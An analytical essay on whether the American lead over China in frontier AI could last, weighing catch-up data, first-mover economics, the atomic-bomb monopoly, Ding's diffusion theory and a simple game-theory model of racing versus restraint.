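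The more extreme possibility is that the leader uses advanced AI to threaten or disable its rival. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could undermine even nuclear deterrence, for example by finding missile submarines or greatly improving missile defences. Anthropic describes a milder scenario, in which an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Amodei says he aims to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should be able to benefit from AI in science and medicine.

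After designing a new weapon, the leading country would still have to build factories, test the equipment and deploy it, and much of that work moves at the speed of construction and manufacturing rather than software. China also has nuclear weapons and capable hackers. If its leaders believed they were about to lose their deterrent for good, they would have strong reasons to sabotage data centres, steal the model or threaten war before the American weapons were ready.

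The length of the lag therefore matters even if the gap in ability becomes enormous. If a follower reaches each level of ability about a year after the leader, the leader has that level to itself for about a year. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that year to stop the follower from ever reaching the same level, or keep developing new advantages faster than the follower could make the old ones harmless.

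## What the record of catch-up says about a lasting lead

When the United States first restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The longest lag in Epoch AI's data since then is 14 months, and recent lags are four to six months. People who doubt that any lead in AI can last rely heavily on this record.

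In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the most direct case against the idea that a government should drop safety rules to move faster, secure an unassailable lead, and deal with the risks afterwards. That plan only makes sense if moving faster produces a lead that rivals can't soon erase.

Abiri argues that money and chips cannot buy a durable lead. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI, almost 12 times China's $9.3 billion. Yet between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the maths test MATH. Those two tests exaggerate the convergence, because by late 2024 the best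 models scored close to the top of both, but broader measures still show the lag shrinking over the same period.

His explanation is that AI spreads by several routes at once, so closing one achieves little. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers released about two thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44 percent the year before. He also points to researchers who change jobs and to the ways Chinese companies have adapted to export controls.

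*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes the same process in more general terms. Once a frontier model has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it gets cheaper, and more and more actors find it worth the cost. A leader that wanted to keep the ability to itself would therefore have to hold back a growing number of rivals, starting with China.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a second reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed little until companies and governments had found uses for them and reorganised their work around them. This usually takes decades. On that view, a head start of a few months in building models hardly matters, because nobody can exploit a new model that fast.

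### Whether the pattern has to continue

One weakness of this argument is that two different theories predict the same record. According to the first, leads in AI always wear off. According to the second, they wear off until AI can do most of the work of AI research, and then the leader pulls away. No model released between 2023 and 2025 could do most of that work, so both theories predict that Chinese developers would keep catching up in those years. The catch-up in that period is therefore no reason to favour one theory over the other.

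The record does count heavily against a third theory, that more money and chips alone can make a lead permanent. Abiri's figures are most useful here because much American policy seems to assume something close to this.

A steady lag is also a poor guide to the future if its causes are changing. Chinese developers kept up partly by renting chips abroad and distilling American models, and both became harder in 2026. AI-assisted research may also start to favour companies with more compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps already noticeable and expected it to become decisive within a few years.

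*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies, since steam engines and electric motors did not design their successors.

Sceptics reasonably object that no amount of catching up can disprove a theory that always puts the decisive period a year or two in the future. Some of the theory's supporters have already postponed their date, and they should be able to say what would count against it. A reasonable test is whether the gap in ability widens as AI takes over more of the research. The gap between public models had not widened by July 2026, which is some evidence for the sceptics.

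The record also covers only released models, so it can't put an upper limit on the lead inside American companies. The best reply is that a company or government can't gain much from a secret model without producing results that others can see, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Following and overtaking

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying American models, their record of catching up shows how quickly they can follow, but it is weak evidence that they could lead.

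However, many countries have started this way. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. Epoch also points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. A developer level with the frontier needs one discovery of its own to go ahead, while a developer a generation behind must also make up the missing generation.

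A follower may be able to prevent a permanent advantage without overtaking the leader. Even if China stayed five months behind for 20 years, the United States would have each new ability to itself for only five months. This is the most important point in Abiri's favour, and it holds whether Chinese developers invent or copy. It fails only if the United States can cut off what they copy from, or do something irreversible within the five months.

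### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Abiri concedes that giving up safety oversight to gain a year of superiority might be rational if that year brought decisive strategic benefits. He doubts that a lead that short would bring them, partly because a rival could acquire the leader's system and modify it.

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. That gap was about ten times as long as the current lag in AI. The United States had already used the weapon in war, but it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

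While only the United States had atomic bombs, some people wanted it to use that lead against the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of atomic weapons. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying much of Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time, and shortly before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. Spies had given Moscow a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and Soviet engineers copied it closely.

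Losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb led the United States to seek one on the hydrogen bomb. President Truman announced in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, that work on it would go ahead. The first American hydrogen bomb test, on 1 November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but the device weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could drop it. The United States tested a more practical design in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test and about 21 months after the test of the more practical design.

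Later followers moved faster still. The United States took more than seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, and China took 32 months.

These cases support Abiri's side, because the United States was alone for four years in having a weapon that looked decisive, yet it didn't gain permanent dominance. But they differ from AI in ways that could make a lead in AI more useful. AI might help design its successors, which an atomic bomb can't do. Using the bomb against the Soviet Union would have killed enormous numbers of people, whereas a government with much better AI might hope to disable a rival's weapons or networks with far less bloodshed, and so be more willing to try. The United States also had to build its bombs slowly, while a company can copy a new model onto all its suitable chips within days.

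Theft helps a follower more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could make a bomb, but a thief who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. The outcome in 1949 also depended on political choices. A more ruthless American government might have attacked the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, so the case doesn't prove that a leading country would never attack a rival to stop it catching up.

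Specialists disagree about how much more capable AI would affect nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines whether such AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause great destruction. If it mainly spreads those means, the first country to build it would gain less from its lead, because its main problem would soon be defending itself against many others.

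### First movers in business

Management researchers have studied how long companies benefit from being first. In *First Movers Advantages*, Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) identified three sources of this benefit: leadership in technology, early control of scarce assets, and the costs customers face in switching to a competitor. They later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they warn readers to be suspicious of any claimed first-mover advantage that lacks a plausible mechanism.

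Technological leadership is hard to keep in AI. Companies can protect a technology with patents, secrecy or experience, but these work less well where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to overtake the leader. Studies from the 1980s found that imitators reproduced patented innovations for about 65 percent of the original cost. Knowledge also leaks quickly, and the studies found that details of new products and processes usually reached competitors within a year. Chinese AI developers are quick by this standard, but not extraordinarily so.

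A leader can stay ahead even if competitors match each of its advances. Samsung was repeatedly first with new generations of DRAM, a type of memory chip. Each time, it began with a dominant market share and little competition on price, and it invested the high profits in being first with the next generation. Competitors caught up with every generation, but Samsung stayed ahead for years. The American position in AI since 2023 looks similar. Each time Chinese developers have caught up, they have matched a model that an American company had already replaced or was about to replace.

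Early control of scarce assets is the strongest of the four mechanisms in AI because of the American advantage in chips. But AI chips become outdated in a few years, unlike longer-lasting assets such as a harbour, so the leader has to keep outcompeting its rivals for new chips.

Many users can switch models easily, since a programmer can often replace one with another by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder when a company builds AI into software its customers already depend on. Abiri notes that believers in a durable lead make this argument, and that Microsoft's Office 365 has more than 400 million paid seats. Such customers bring in revenue that can buy chips, but they don't prevent a foreign government from using a different model.

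Network effects are also weak for chatbots, because one person gains little when another starts using the same one. They matter more for open-weight models, because programmers benefit from tools that others have built for the same model. Alibaba's Qwen now has this advantage, though it was not the first popular open-weight family. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, but lengthened it for large pioneers and for those with more radical products.

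Montgomery and Lieberman also listed four advantages of entering late, and Chinese developers have clearly had three of them. They benefit from research that others paid for, they wait to see which approaches work, and they use the arrival of new methods, such as reasoning, as a chance to catch up. The fourth is an established company's reluctance to replace its own products. American developers show little sign of this reluctance, since they release new models every few months.

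By this theory, the American lead rests mainly on chips and lasts as long as American companies can keep renewing it. Evidence from other industries suggests that could be a long time, because a pioneer can keep benefiting long after the first imitator arrives. One study of 46 major product innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. Another study, which used a different sample, found that pioneers stayed more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years.

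Lieberman and Montgomery nevertheless conclude that all such advantages erode eventually. But their evidence comes from companies that compete under the law. A company that is briefly ahead in photocopiers can't bomb its competitors' factories or hack their computers to stop them from catching up, but a government might. The business evidence is therefore a better guide to AI markets than to a decisive strategic advantage.

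### Whether invention or adoption decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to invent gets too much attention, even in competition between countries. In an interview, Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he says the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the most advanced inventions.

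His 2024 book on the subject examines three contests. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to use. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes and machine tools across more industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely, and the United States kept its lead.

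If Ding is right, the United States is better than China at spreading new technology, an advantage that does not depend on being months ahead in frontier models. For his 2023 testimony to a commission that advises Congress, he divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure innovation and those that measure how well a country spreads new technology. China's average world ranking was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on the others, where the United States averaged 26.9. Ding made the same case in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), where he compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also better at inventing technology than at adopting it.

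Ding's figures predate ChatGPT, and Anthropic now worries that China is adopting AI faster than the US. Both are reasons to update the figures, but Anthropic's worry also supports Ding's main point that adoption can matter more than invention.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, raise two objections to Ding's theory. One is that it involves such long delays that a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it. The other comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers quickly and can copy itself. In Ding's historical cases, adoption was slow largely because people had to learn new skills. If AI systems could do much of the adapting themselves, adoption might take a few years, and an early lead in ability would matter more.

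Ding also told the commission that his argument applies mainly to economic growth and less to military power. He and Allan Dafoe have studied the military effects of electricity. According to his *Research* page, these effects were broad and slow, and favoured armed forces that could draw on a strong electrical industry. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months would have little military value. Hacking may be an exception, because an army can start using a model to find flaws in an enemy's networks almost as soon as training ends.

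His theory allows for a lasting lead. In 2023 he expected America to keep its lead over China in science and technology, though he attributed this to America's broader base of skills. The best way to preserve such a lead is to train more engineers and admit more foreign students, and a government can do both without relaxing safety rules.

### What a short lag does to the incentive to race

The American government has publicly committed to winning what it calls an economic and technological race, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. Part of this disagreement depends on how long the winner would stay ahead.

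A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two equally capable countries each decide whether to race or hold back. For each month one country is ahead, it gains half a point and the other loses half a point. Each country that races also creates a risk of accidents, which takes three points from both countries. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect to gain nothing from the lead and to lose six points from the risk of accidents. The table gives one country's expected result.

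| How long the lead lasts | Value of being first | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −5 |
| 12 months | 6 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 years | 60 | 57 | 0 | −6 | −63 |

Each country does better by holding back if a lead lasts four months and by racing if it lasts a year, whatever the other does. With these numbers, the change comes at six months. If a lead lasts a year, both countries race and end up with −6, although they could have had 0 by holding back together.

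The length of the lead also determines how reliable inspections have to be. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and one considers cheating. If inspectors catch it in time, both go back to racing and the cheater's payoff is −6. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three if a lead lasts a year, or 90 percent if it lasts ten years. Inspections that reliable would be difficult to achieve. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that arms control mechanisms were never designed for the inputs that AI depends on.

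A short lag seems to favor an agreement if the countries are level, as the example assumes, but in practice one is ahead. A leader that is 14 months ahead can pause for six months and still lead by eight. A leader that is only five months ahead would end up a month behind, provided the follower kept up its pace without new American models to learn from. American officials therefore have more reason to fear a pause now than they had in 2023.

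The follower also has more reason to race when the gap is small. Suppose the leader is racing and the follower has a 5 percent chance of getting there first if it races too. With the same values as before, racing is worthwhile for the follower only if the winner's lead would last more than five years. If better models raise its chance to 30 percent, that threshold falls to ten months.

The record of catch-up shows that the US and China are only a short time apart today, but it gives much less information about how long the eventual winner would stay ahead. A government may therefore believe both that the race is close and that the winner's lead would be permanent, which is the combination of beliefs that makes restraint hardest.

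Abiri describes how this has affected diplomacy. Washington has rejected proposals for a global pause or strict limits on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing endorses general principles but opposes any framework that might constrain its progress. In his reading, the declaration that governments signed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, bound them only to meet again.

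The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1946. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only once an international authority was inspecting every country's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union, three years from a bomb of its own, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and would not accept inspections that might leave it permanently behind. In 1952, US advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement that neither side would test one, but the government went ahead with the test.

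Both governments can change these incentives without first settling how long a lead would last. Anything that reduces what the winner could do to the loser, such as better cyber defences or nuclear forces that are harder to disable, lowers the value of being first. The two countries could also share ways of preventing accidents. Ding found that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe between 1961 and 1963, in one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, but withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s. The complex methods were harder to share because scientists had to work closely together to pass them on, which made it harder to protect secrets. AI developers would face the same difficulty if a method for making a model safer also revealed how to make it more capable.
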